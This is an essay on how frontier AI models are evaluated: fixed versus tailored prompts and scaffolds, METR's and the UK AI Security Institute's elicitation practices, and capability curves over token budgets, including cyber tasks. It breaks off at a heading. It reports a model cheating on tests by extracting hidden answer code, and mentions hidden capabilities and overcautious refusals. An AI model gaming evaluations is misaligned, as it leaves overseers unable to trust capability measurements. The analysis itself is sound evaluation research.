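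Holding a protocol constant also proved difficult. HAL's software translated "high" reasoning effort into 4,096 tokens for Anthropic's models, but OpenAI does not publish how many tokens its "high" setting allows. One hosting company replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name. Most results come from a single run, because repeating the more expensive benchmarks would have cost thousands of dollars per model.

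### When the same prompt is unfair

Critics object that one procedure can suit one model and handicap another, so using the same procedure doesn't guarantee that it elicits both models' capabilities equally well. For example, two models might take a 100-question test that gives one point for each correct answer, with a fixed prompt that ends "Leave the answer blank if you are unsure." Model A answers every question anyway and gets 60 right. Model B leaves 30 blank and gets 56 of the other 70 right, so Model A scores higher, 60 to 56.

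The evaluator then deletes the sentence and runs both models again. Model A still scores 60. Model B now attempts the 30 questions it had skipped and gets 12 right, for a total of 68. The evaluator treated both models identically in each run and never changed the scoring. Scores under the first prompt depended on both knowledge and willingness to answer when unsure, and the models differed in both.

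AssistantBench, one of HAL's benchmarks, includes a similar instruction that tells agents not to guess. Kapoor and colleagues found that this lowered the accuracy of some models. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, declined to answer even when it had found the right information, because it was not sure the information was sufficient.

Reversals also occur with ordinary prompts. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) tested six models with the fixed prompt of HELM, a widely used evaluation framework, and with four alternatives, scoring all answers the same way. On 1,000 school mathematics problems, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat GPT-4o by 84.0% to 81.1% with HELM's prompt, but GPT-4o won by 90.7% to 83.1% with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. When each model had its best prompt, rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks, although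 o3 Mini kept the best average rank. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) found that rankings before and after tuning the prompt for each model had an average Kendall's tau correlation below 0.5. If there are no ties, more than a quarter of model pairs changed order on average.

A simple scaffold may still favour some models over others. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit organisation, runs every model on SWE-bench Pro in Terminus-2 "to ensure a fair comparison". CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* checks this choice by comparing Terminus-2 with Codex CLI. GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% in Terminus-2 and 54.7% in Codex CLI, and the small GPT-5.4 nano scored 37.4% and 52.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in Terminus-2, higher than the 53.4% that Anthropic had reported. Opus 4.6 is six points ahead of GPT-5.4 in CAIS's uniform setup but four points behind in the developers'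 own figures.

Defenders can point out that scaffolds tend to have similar average scores over many models. Liu and Han found that three scaffolds' average scores over seven models differed by at most 1.5 points on the hard SWE-bench tasks. But each scaffold was best for two of the models, and two scaffolds tied on the seventh. On Terminal-Bench 4, Li and colleagues found that each of their four general scaffolds outscored the other three for at least one of five models, sometimes by a single task. Whichever scaffold an evaluator chooses as the standard, some models will probably score lower than they could with another.

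HAL's maintainers reached a similar conclusion in December 2025. They had assumed that one scaffold could serve all models because models and scaffolds were loosely coupled. In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, they report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent and 78% in Claude Code. They suggest that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions hinder stronger models. Nadgir and colleagues later found that Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks in a corrected version of the benchmark using CORE-Agent, which does not fit easily with either explanation. The maintainers said they were considering scaffolds suited to particular models.

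### Standardising scoring and standardising generation

The best reply to the objection is to divide the protocol into a part g for generating outputs, which covers prompts and settings, and a part s for scoring them, which covers criteria and graders. The score then becomes S(m, g, s, T). The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science makes this distinction and recommends that s always be comparable across models. How far to standardise g depends on what the evaluator wants to learn.

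If a company plans to sell an assistant whose instructions forbid guessing, it should keep that instruction in the prompt for both models, and the right comparison in the example above is 60 to 56. An evaluator who wants to know how many of the questions each model can answer should use a prompt that gets the model to try, and may need a different prompt for each model. In both cases, a correct answer should earn one point whichever model gave it. Epoch AI makes a similar distinction for agents, using a standard scaffold to compare models and leading products such as Claude Code to assess frontier capabilities.

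Standardised scoring still needs checking. When the HAL team examined Opus 4.5's failures in Claude Code, it found eight tasks where the scoring code had rejected acceptable answers and one task that was no longer possible. Corrections raised the score from 78% to 95%. The faults had been hard to see when the best agents solved about 20% of the tasks, partly because Opus 4.5 often used valid methods that the designers had not expected. On the leaderboard page *CORE-Bench Hard*, only Opus 4.5's entry in Claude Code has a manually corrected score, so its 95.5% is not comparable with the 62.2% that Claude Sonnet 4.5 received from automatic scoring in the same scaffold.

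Evaluators can also use the same tuning method for every model while letting the resulting prompts differ. Aali and colleagues gave every model the same automatic prompt optimisers, the same number of trials, and tuning questions separate from the test. The effect still varied by model. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, one optimiser raised the small Qwen3 4B's score from 44.9% to 68.6% and lowered Llama 3.3 70B's from 64.7% to 56.5%.

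Another compromise is to put several developers' preferred tools into one scaffold. The scaffold in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* evaluation offers every model both an Anthropic-style text editor and an OpenAI-style tool for applying changes. This removes one source of unfairness, but there may be others that nobody has noticed.

### What a fixed-procedure score supports

Scores under p₀ support a repeatable comparison of models under p₀, provided that the gap between them exceeds the margin of error. A company that will use the models in much the same way may need nothing more. Scores remain comparable only while the protocol stays the same. When Epoch AI upgraded its SWE-bench Verified scaffold and token limits in February 2026, scores rose significantly. Epoch AI had to retest key models, and its default graph now omits all results from before the upgrade.

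A fixed protocol can also mislead evaluators about progress. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored nine points below the older Opus 4.1 at reproducing papers when both ran in CORE-Agent, but 36 points above it when both ran in Claude Code. The nine-point deficit is four of 45 tasks in single runs, so it may be chance, but the 36-point lead is 16 tasks. An evaluator who ran the two models only in CORE-Agent would have missed a large improvement.

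A low score under p₀ is also weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, and comparing the model with others under the same protocol does not show how much the protocol lowered its score. With a safety threshold of 65%, Model B would score below the threshold under the prompt that forbids guessing, but above it if one sentence were deleted from that prompt.

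## The case for eliciting each model as far as it will go

People who want to misuse a model have no reason to keep to an evaluator's standard prompt. They can delete the sentence that forbids guessing, write a new scaffold, pay for more computing time, or fine-tune the model if they have its parameters. On the maximal view, an evaluation of danger should therefore estimate the best performance a determined user could get. This means evaluators should adapt the prompts, tools and settings to each model, but standardise which tasks they tune on, when they stop and what they record.

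If P is the set of protocols an evaluator tries, the reported score is

S_max(m, T) = the highest S(m, p, T) for any p in P

On the same tasks, a larger P can raise this number but cannot lower it, so a specification based on the maximal view has to say how evaluators should choose P.

*UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of the AI Security Institute's first tests, calls it essential to elicit a model's full capabilities as far as possible. The institute asks developers to let it switch off safeguards and fine-tune the model, and to hold regular discussions between it and the staff who know which elicitation techniques suit the model. Without that help, an outside evaluator cannot try some of the protocols that belong in P.

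### Sorting failures by how easily more work would fix them

METR's March 2024 guidelines were the first detailed attempt at rules for elicitation. They were written mainly for tests of autonomy, the ability to carry out long tasks on a computer without human help. They are meant to let an evaluator estimate what a moderate amount of elicitation could achieve without doing all of it. The evaluator does some basic elicitation, studies the remaining failures, and judges which ones further work would easily fix.

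Basic elicitation includes fine-tuning the model to follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal over many steps. The evaluator also gives it the best available scaffold. At a minimum, the model must be able to reason in writing before it acts, use a command line and handle tasks too long for it to read at once. If there are several versions of the model or scaffold, the evaluator uses the one that scores highest. As a check, the model should not be noticeably worse than older models at basics such as formatting tool calls correctly.

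The evaluator then sorts the remaining failures into three types.

| Type | Meaning | Examples | Treatment on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | An easy fix exists and works on nearly all tasks | A bug cuts off the instructions; the model refuses on ethical grounds; it submits an unchecked answer with budget to spare | Fix and rerun, patch the run and continue, or count it as a success |
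| Real | No obvious fix exists | The model misunderstands a hard technical concept; it cannot use information from earlier in the task | Normally leave as a failure |
| Tradeoff | A fix for one task may cause harm on others | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens; the browser misreads an unusual website | Patch it, or fix it on the development set and leave any that remain |

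Some of the boundaries between types of failure are subtle. If a model fails because it lacks a fact that would help on every task, such as today's date, the failure is spurious, because one line in the prompt would fix it, but if it lacks a hint that would help on only one task, the failure is real. METR classes a browser's inability to display a particular web page as a tradeoff rather than an ordinary bug, because writing special code for one website would fit the scaffold too closely to the task.

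Bad habits are harder to classify than bugs. METR proposes that a habit is spurious if an attentive person with no special expertise could notice and correct it, GPT-4 could learn to identify it accurately, and it recurs with errors mostly in the same direction. By the last condition, always assuming tasks are easier than they are is a spurious problem, while sometimes overestimating and sometimes underestimating how many tokens an approach will take is a real one.

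### When to stop and what to declare

An evaluator following METR's guidelines works through the development set in rounds, fixing the most important causes of failure each time. The evaluator can stop once every spurious failure has a fix or patch and they have either addressed all major types of failure, or addressed the top five and found that new types keep appearing. The top-five rule suits long tasks, where removing one obstacle often lets the model advance to the next, so new failures might never stop appearing.

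The rule still leaves room for disagreement. One team might count all tool errors as a single cause of failure, while another counts four kinds of tool error separately and reaches five causes much sooner. A cause also counts as "addressed" once the evaluator has made a good-faith attempt to fix it, even if the attempt didn't work.

On the test set, the evaluator reads every run that fell short of the best possible score and writes down why. A third party can then use the transcripts to check that each of these runs has an explanation and that the evaluator had an accepted reason for not fixing the failure. For example, the failure may never have appeared on the development set, or a fix that worked there may not have worked on the test set.

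METR also lists warning signs. Scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of ten on repeated runs of one task may mean that the instructions are ambiguous or that a tool sometimes crashes. Frequent failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation. If the score on the development set is much higher than on the test set, the evaluator may have tuned too closely to the development tasks.

METR's guidelines deliberately make it easier to raise a score than to lower one. Evaluators may exclude or repeat runs with spurious failures, but if this significantly lowers the total, METR treats it as evidence of gaming. It recommends changing a task because of suspicious successes only if the code has a clear bug or a new test with people shows that the task has become much easier. A surprisingly high score is not enough to show that the model memorised the answer. These rules suit evaluations meant to avoid underestimates,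 but they would be a poor way to compare two products.

Finally, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they used is large enough to cover later improvements. METR does not expect them to rule out every surprise, because if another team tried 100 strategies, one might produce a large gain within a week. The evaluators vouch only that no known approach would predictably do so. In a companion protocol, METR asks whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the test score.

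The declarations can be checked by asking another team to beat the score or by comparing the model's later performance with the projection. If the other team fails to beat the score, the declaration could still be wrong. Experiments with deliberately hidden capabilities are a more direct test.

In 2024 it was still unclear how well the method worked. METR had not used it in a full evaluation, and had not confirmed by experiment that the three types of failure are natural groups or that they respond to elicitation as expected. It planned to run the whole procedure on a reference model, such as GPT-4, to find out what score to expect, but had not done so.

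### What METR does now

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page updated through May 2026, describes a simpler process. The team chooses a scaffold on a small development set and adjusts it to remove spurious failures. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger test set, about 1,000 runs in all. Software and staff flag runs in which the model may have cheated, and several people review those runs and settle the scores. The team also checks whether the model had enough tokens. The runs should take about a day, but faults in the tasks or equipment usually stretch the whole process to at least one or two weeks.

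The page retains the 2024 guidelines' separation of development and test tasks and their repair of spurious failures. It does not mention fine-tuning, the top-five rule or the two declarations, so a reader cannot tell whether METR still uses them.

In METR's comparison of its own scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the researcher added messages that told the model how much of its token budget it had left, and made the software retry requests that timed out. Even with these changes, GPT-5 often ended a run in Codex by offering further help to a user who did not exist. In one Claude Code run, Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

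The 2024 guidelines would probably class GPT-5's habit as spurious, since they list mistaking an automated task for work with a human among spurious failures. Opus's habit looks more like a tradeoff, because a model that abandons its plans too readily will also fail. The researcher thought that extra prompting, such as encouragement not to give up early, might improve performance moderately. An evaluator who knew this could still make the 2024 declaration, which concerns only dramatic improvements.

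METR has also come to rely on information from developers. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" that OpenAI answered about GPT-5. The answers made METR more confident that its capability measurements were not misleading. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR again used OpenAI's statements, including some about elicitation, alongside its own tests.

This reliance was greater in one recent case. METR (2026) concluded, from observations in September, that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. The conclusion rested mainly on one task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher at Anthropic. A developer can report things that no outsider could learn in two weeks of testing. But a third party cannot check a developer's questionnaire answers against transcripts,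 as the 2024 guidelines allow for the evaluator's decisions.

### Treating elicitation as an experiment

The AI Security Institute describes elicitation as "part science, part craft". Its structured protocol, a checklist that its staff developed over about two months, applies ordinary experimental practice to the scientific part. Researchers establish a baseline to measure how much a new prompt or tool adds, choose the type of analysis, and run a pilot study, which can expose faults before the full experiment.

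They also record techniques that did not work, so that colleagues need not try them again. The record is useful to outside readers too, because the best of many attempts can look good by luck. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 50 tasks. Each prompt has a true success rate of 60%, and chance affects each result independently. The standard deviation of one score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about seven points. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 73% on average, even though all the prompts are equally good. On new tasks, the winning prompt would score about 60% on average.

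A separate test set removes this bias, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls tuning and reporting on the same tasks one of the commonest and most consequential mistakes in elicitation. Citing the UK protocol for more detail, it recommends dividing the tasks into three groups with no overlap:

- an exploratory set of about two to five items, for trying things by hand and reading the model's answers closely
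- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, for comparing prompts, settings and other choices
- an evaluation set, typically 20–30%, for the final score only

Separating the exploratory items prevents a prompt from being scored on the questions its author had in mind while writing it. The tuning set then serves as the development set, and the evaluation set as the test set. Evaluators should not look at the evaluation set while they tune.

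Splitting the tasks removes the upward bias but makes the score much noisier when there are few tasks. With 50 tasks, an evaluator might use three for exploration, 35 for tuning and 12 for evaluation. At a success rate of 60%, the standard deviation of a score on 12 tasks is about 14 points, twice the figure for all 50. The International Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the number of tuning tasks usually matters more than their share. With 500 tasks, an evaluator could still tune on 35 and keep more than 450 for the final score.

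This advice can be reconciled with METR's, which lets evaluators repair spurious failures after they have seen the test results. The International Network also expects evaluators to find bugs during the final run and, where necessary, repeat the affected parts. Evaluators can follow both sets of advice by making only repairs that would be right for any task, such as restoring cut-off instructions, and leaving the prompt alone. If they rewrite the prompt because of what they read in the failed runs, they have turned the evaluation set into a second tuning set and need new tasks.

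The AI Security Institute leaves more of elicitation to judgment. Under its checklist, researchers should fix egregious failures, make sure the model uses its tools properly and exhaust the prompting techniques that could help. The institute treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation as "evolving norms", which a working group coordinates. Its public description doesn't specify when the techniques count as exhausted, whereas METR's top-five rule at least provides a criterion.

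### How two teams can turn 60% into 66% or 76%

Evaluators' discretion affects the score most directly when they classify failures as real or spurious. Suppose a model solves 30 of 50 test tasks (60%). Two teams read the transcripts of the 20 failures and, as METR allows, count the spurious ones as successes. One team finds eight spurious failures and reports 38 of 50 (76%). The other finds three and reports 33 of 50 (66%). If the safety threshold is 70%, the teams reach opposite conclusions from the same runs.

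Suppose they agree on three runs, in which the model refused or the software crashed, and disagree on five:

- In two runs, the model gave up with most of its token budget left.
- In another two, the browser could not display a page that the model needed.
- In the last, the model was allowed a limited number of queries and wasted them with a script that did not print the results.

Written categories would settle most of the disagreement. METR lists giving up early as a spurious failure, so the stricter team has to add two. It lists the browser problem as a tradeoff, so the more generous team has to remove two, unless it decided during development to patch such failures. The list does not clearly cover the wasted queries. METR saw Claude Opus 4.5 make this mistake in several runs, and a recurring error in one direction suggests a spurious failure. But a warning to use fewer queries might hurt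 the model on other tasks, which suggests a tradeoff. If the teams still disagree about that run, they report 72% and 70%, a gap of two points instead of ten.

However, both teams could follow METR's guidelines and still disagree about the browser, because the guidelines let evaluators choose how to handle tradeoffs. If the more generous team patched the browser and the other team didn't, the first would report 76% and the second 70%. A specification therefore has to either make this choice for evaluators or require them to write it down before they open the test set.

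The choice between rerunning a task and counting it as a success also matters, because a repaired run might still fail for another reason. If half of all repaired runs succeed, the original eight spurious failures would yield four successes and a score of 68%, and the original three would yield 1.5 on average and a score of 63%. Even if the teams kept their original labels, the gap would be half as large as when every spurious failure counts as a success. Rerunning costs more, but it tests whether the model can complete the task instead of assuming that it can.

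Double coding helps with cases that the written categories leave unclear. Two people label every failed transcript without seeing each other's labels, and a third resolves the disagreements. Evaluators can also report how well the first two agreed. If the two teams' original labels came from two such people, they would match on 15 of 20 runs, or 75%. This sounds respectable, but most of the labels are "not spurious", so two people who assigned labels at random in the same proportions would match 57% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

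κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.75 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57), or about 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. After the teams apply the written categories, one disagreement remains and kappa is about 0.88.

The International Network recommends sorting failures systematically, and suggests measuring agreement between graders when a language model does the scoring. Evaluators could measure agreement on failure labels in the same way. Neither the International Network nor METR's guidelines report how often two reviewers put a failure in the same category, so these invented numbers only illustrate the method. If the categories were hard to apply, evaluators would see a low kappa before anyone relied on the score.

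Evaluators' discretion has had a much larger effect in practice. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. Counting these runs as failures, as METR normally does, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270.

Another team that followed METR's rule for cheating and flagged the same runs would also get the official figure of 11.3 hours, but that would not make it a good estimate of what the model can do. When the model cheats in a run, we can't tell whether it could have solved the task honestly. METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often models cheat, so better elicitation might have shown whether the model could solve some of these tasks honestly. METR did not consider any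 of the three figures a robust measurement.

### Whether the score measures the model or the team

Critics of the maximal view object that "best effort" depends on whose effort it is. A skilled team with a large budget will try more and better protocols than two people with a week. If the first team reports 76% for one model and the second reports 66% for another, the gap may reflect the difference between the teams, even if both sort failures identically.

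METR designed its 2024 protocol for a small team with about a month and a few million dollars, while its current time-horizon evaluations take a week or two. METR also skips some models, and as of May 2026 it had published no time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. A procedure that takes a lot of work per model will leave more models untested.

Supporters of the maximal view can reply that effort is itself measurable. The International Network tells evaluators to document what they changed in each iteration, why they changed it and how the result moved, including settings they later discarded. If the team adds the hours it spent, the log becomes a record of what the effort bought. An invented log might look like this:

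| Person-hours | Protocols tried | Best score on the tuning set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 46% |
| 10 | 6 | 57% |
| 20 | 13 | 62% |
| 40 | 24 | 64% |
| 80 | 45 | 65% |

If the team had stopped after ten hours, a reader would have good reason to expect more work to raise the score, but after 80 hours, more of the same work would probably add little. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, which describes the AI Security Institute's work, points out that a pass rate alone cannot show how much each extra unit of engineering effort would improve the result. A log provides part of that information.

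A plateau in a team's log means only that the team's own ideas have stopped producing gains. A team could spend 80 hours adjusting prompts for CORE-Agent and reach a plateau, even though Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on CORE-Bench in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent. A reader could at least see from the log that the team never tried another scaffold.

Evaluators can also cap effort, for example at 40 person-hours or 25 protocols per model, so that an underfunded team and a wealthy one work under the same limit. But a cap on hours counts an expert's hour the same as a beginner's, and a cap on attempts counts a one-word edit the same as a new scaffold. Automatic prompt optimisers, which the International Network permits, can try hundreds of prompts while nobody is working, so a cap on hours would hardly limit them. A workable rule would probably cap hours, attempts and spending on computing,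 and require the team to say who did the work.

If effort is capped, however, an evaluator cannot claim to have found the model's limit. The reported score is the best that a certain kind of team achieved with a certain amount of work. Another team can try to reproduce that result, which it could not do if the only standard were "as far as the model will go".

The right cap depends on which actors the evaluation is meant to represent. The AI Security Institute uses elicitation experiments to model malicious actors with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power. Forty hours might be more than a curious individual would spend but far less than a state agency would. If an evaluator cannot match the strongest adversary's effort, METR's companion protocol suggests adjusting the score upwards, for example to allow for some months of further elicitation.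 METR had only rough estimates of how large such adjustments should be.

Readers can judge whether the cap was high enough only if they know what the evaluators did. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends that developers publish enough detail about their elicitation for observers to see how powerful it was. Even a well-documented score eventually goes out of date. UK AISI lists new agent frameworks and elicitation methods among its reasons to retest a model.

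## The case for reporting capability as a curve over compute

Any cap on computing is a choice, and a different cap could have produced a different score. Supporters of the capability-curve view want evaluators to vary the cap and report all the results. If b is the token budget and p is now the rest of the protocol, the evaluator reports

S(m, p, b, T) for every b up to the largest budget tested

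and readers look up the budget that fits their question. A company choosing a coding assistant might want to know what a model achieves for 50 cents a task. A government worried about a hostile state would look at the right-hand end of the curve. "Compute" here means the computing a model uses while it works on a task, not the computing used to train it.

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argued in his 2026 conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* that single-number benchmarks obscure trends in both capability and safety. He had in mind a gap in spending. Evaluators typically spend less than $100 on a safety evaluation, while a determined state could easily spend $10 million running a model, according to the slides of a 2026 lecture for Stanford CS224R. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also recommends reporting capability as a curve over compute, based on its own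 tests. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) treats any score from a curve that is still rising as a lower bound.

The case for reporting a curve depends on how steep it is. In a review of capability metrics, METR (2026) accepts a single score when extra spending hardly changes it, provided the evaluator allowed a reasonable amount. When extra spending keeps improving the score substantially, a single score leaves out too much.

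### How evaluators make a curve

An evaluator can measure success at every budget with one set of runs under a high token cap, as long as the software records how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded in each run. A run counts as a failure at every budget below that number and a success at every budget at or above it. Averaging the runs at each budget gives the curve.

Suppose an evaluator makes ten runs with a cap of 10 million tokens. Two succeed within 1 million tokens, two more within 5 million, and one at 9 million. The model gives up in three runs and is still working at the cap in the other two. The curve shows a success rate of 20% at 1 million tokens, 40% at 5 million and 50% at 10 million.

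The two unfinished runs are what statisticians call censored observations. The evaluator knows only that the model needed more than 10 million tokens, if it would have succeeded at all. With a cap of 50 million tokens, the score would have been between 50% and 70%. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) instead counts runs that exceed their budget as failures. This is correct for measuring what a model can do within a given budget, but it would mislead a reader who took the final score for the model's limit.

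METR points out that reading low-budget results off one long run, instead of doing a separate run at each budget, also assumes that the model's behaviour doesn't depend on the budget it expects. A model that expects 50 million tokens may spend the first million exploring, and its curve would then understate what it could do with a budget of one million. METR still thinks evaluators should ideally tell the model its budget. Kassianik and colleagues didn't tell their agents about the cost cap, which makes it valid to read low-budget results off a long run but may elicit less of the agents' capability. Nobody seems to know how much the expected budget changes the results.

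The evaluator must also decide how to divide the token budget. Ten million tokens can go to one long attempt or to ten attempts of a million each, and the two choices produce different curves for the same model.

### The June 2026 study

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI (2026), is the most thorough test of the view so far. It covers six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. All ran in the same simple scaffold, a loop of acting and reading the result. When the history grew past 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary. A model could submit up to 999 answers in a run, but a second model ended the run if three or more answers in a row were equivalent.

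Each model attempted each of the 398 tasks five times without feedback, when it was told only that its answer had been saved, and five times with feedback, when it was told whether the answer was correct. This came to nearly 24,000 runs across all models. A run earned credit if any of its answers was correct, even if the model later submitted a different one.

The benchmarks cover command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.0), software repair (SWE-bench Pro), advanced mathematics (FrontierMath), expert knowledge (Humanity's Last Exam) and medical conversations (HealthBench). In the table, the gain is the average rise in score, in points, when the budget increases from the largest that published evaluations typically allow to the study's cap.

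| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget | Cap | Gain | Models still improving at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 86 | up to 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 | All six |
| SWE-bench Pro | 100 | up to 16M | 30M | 0.3 | Some, depending on feedback |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1M | 10M | 11.7 | Mostly the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 | Opus 4.6; with feedback, also Opus 4 |
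| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 | None |

In the Terminal-Bench row, all six models were still improving but gained little, partly because the gain was measured from a high token budget. Terminal-Bench limits time instead of tokens, with limits from ten minutes to 3.3 hours and a median of 15 minutes. McFadyen and colleagues converted these limits to between 0.9 and 7.3 million tokens and measured the gain from the top of that range. AISI's July article starts from 1 million tokens and reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks.

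The other reason is that the bar for "still improving" is low. A curve qualifies if it rises by at least 0.3 points over the last doubling of tokens, which is a rate of one point per tenfold increase. With 100 tasks and five runs of each, two late successes in 500 runs are enough, and on FrontierMath one in 60 runs is enough. Some of the mixed results for SWE-bench Pro and FrontierMath may therefore be due to chance. The 11.7-point gain on FrontierMath represents an average of only 1.4 more tasks solved.

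On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. The much larger cap rarely affected a run, because more than 99% of runs ended when the model repeated its answer. The models had no tools on this benchmark and no obvious way to check their advice, which fits AISI's view that extra compute helps most where an agent can test its own work. McFadyen and colleagues also mention other possible causes, including gaps in the models' knowledge, an unsuitable scaffold and limits of the grading model.

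Without feedback, repeated answers ended more than 90% of runs on every benchmark except Terminal-Bench, where about a third of runs used up their tokens. A flat curve on the other four benchmarks therefore depends on the stopping rule as well as the model. A scaffold that pushed the model to try a new approach might have made the curve rise later.

Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues divided this progress into reach (the share of tasks a model solves in at least two runs), reliability (how often it solves the tasks within its reach) and efficiency (how few tokens it needs to solve them). Reach improved on all five benchmarks and a set of cyber tasks, reliability on all of these except HealthBench, and efficiency on only four of the six. A low fixed budget could miss much of this progress because it ends runs on harder tasks before newer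 models can solve them.

Dividing the same number of tokens among ten shorter runs, and counting a task as solved if any run succeeded, raised the average score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but by only about three points on FrontierMath and SWE-bench Pro and six on Terminal-Bench. Newer models tended to benefit less. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did better on FrontierMath with one long run than with ten short ones.

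HealthBench had the largest gain from short runs, from 50% to 78%, but part of that gain may come from grading errors. The grading model's scores differed from those of two stronger models by a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out because they are about equally common in both directions. They would cancel in an average, but the highest-scoring of ten attempts is more likely to be one that the grader overrated.

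The researchers also found that, of 61 published sources for these benchmarks, 42 gave no token budget and 47 gave no time limit. Without these limits, readers cannot tell where on the curve the reported scores lie.

### Evidence from cyber tasks

Scores rise furthest with added compute in tests of hacking. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular tested models on some of their private tasks with far larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models make productive use of 10 to 50 times the typical budget. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

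AISI found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points:

S ≈ a + c × log₂(b)

Here a sets the height of the curve and c is the gain per doubling. If c is five points, going from 1 to 2 million tokens adds five points, and so does going from 25 to 50 million, which costs 25 times as much. The individual runs were still fairly cheap, at about $10 on average with AISI's 50-million-token cap and never more than $60.

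McFadyen and colleagues reused AISI's cyber results in their June study. All ten models tested on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, where a model must break into a system to find a hidden string, were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI also runs The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found gains of up to 59% between 10 and 100 million tokens, with no plateau. In later data, two of five models plateaued. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so at a low score, apparently because it could not complete the rest of the attack, and Claude Mythos Preview did so near the top.

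These results may not carry over to other tasks. AISI notes that METR's results suggest weaker gains on some software engineering tasks. In a joint exercise by members of the International Network, a larger token budget barely helped one model.

Extrapolation is risky even for hacking. Going from Brown's $100 to $10 million takes about 17 doublings. A model that scores 40% at $100 and gains five points per doubling would reach 100% after 12, so the curve must flatten somewhere before $10 million, and measurements up to $100 don't show where.

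### Time horizons depend on the budget

A model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, also depends on the token budget. In AISI's July estimates for hacking tasks, which use a success rate of 80%, the best models had a horizon of roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million.

A fixed budget lowers the horizon because it cuts off the longest tasks first. For 78 of its own tasks and 211 of METR's, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed with the time the task takes a skilled person. Tokens grew as a power of human time, with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens.

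The token budget also changes how fast models appear to improve. Among models released in the year before July 2026, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A difference that large would, for example, shorten the time it takes horizons to double from eight months to five. A government that planned its defences around the slower trend would have less time than it expected.

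The 14-hour figure is less secure than the two-hour one. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explained that the institute kept the 2.5-million cap partly because models succeeded too often without it for horizons to be calculated. The longest task in the set took 12 hours, and only six took eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt even with the cap. AISI's July estimates use a penalised fit, a statistical method that discourages extreme values, but a 14-hour horizon is still longer than the longest task listed in May.

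AISI's decision to keep the cap in May is also the best argument for a fixed budget. A low cap leaves room for models to differ, and using the same cap each time makes results comparable over the years, though AISI acknowledged that the cap understated what models could do. Reporting a curve can keep both benefits, since anyone tracking a trend can compare the curves at 2.5 million tokens, provided that the models' behaviour doesn't depend on the cap.

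A horizon that rises with the budget need not mean that models succeed only by brute force. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* distinguishes two reasons why costs rise. Models take on larger tasks, which would also cost more if people did them, and they spend more relative to what a person would cost for the same task. At $150 an hour, 14 hours of an expert's time costs $2,100. In the March study, AISI's most expensive run at its 50-million-token cap cost less than $60, and runs on some of Irregular's hardest tasks cost nearly $100. If the newest models cost anything like that, the extra tokens are a small expense for an attacker who would otherwise have to hire someone.

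### How large a budget is enough

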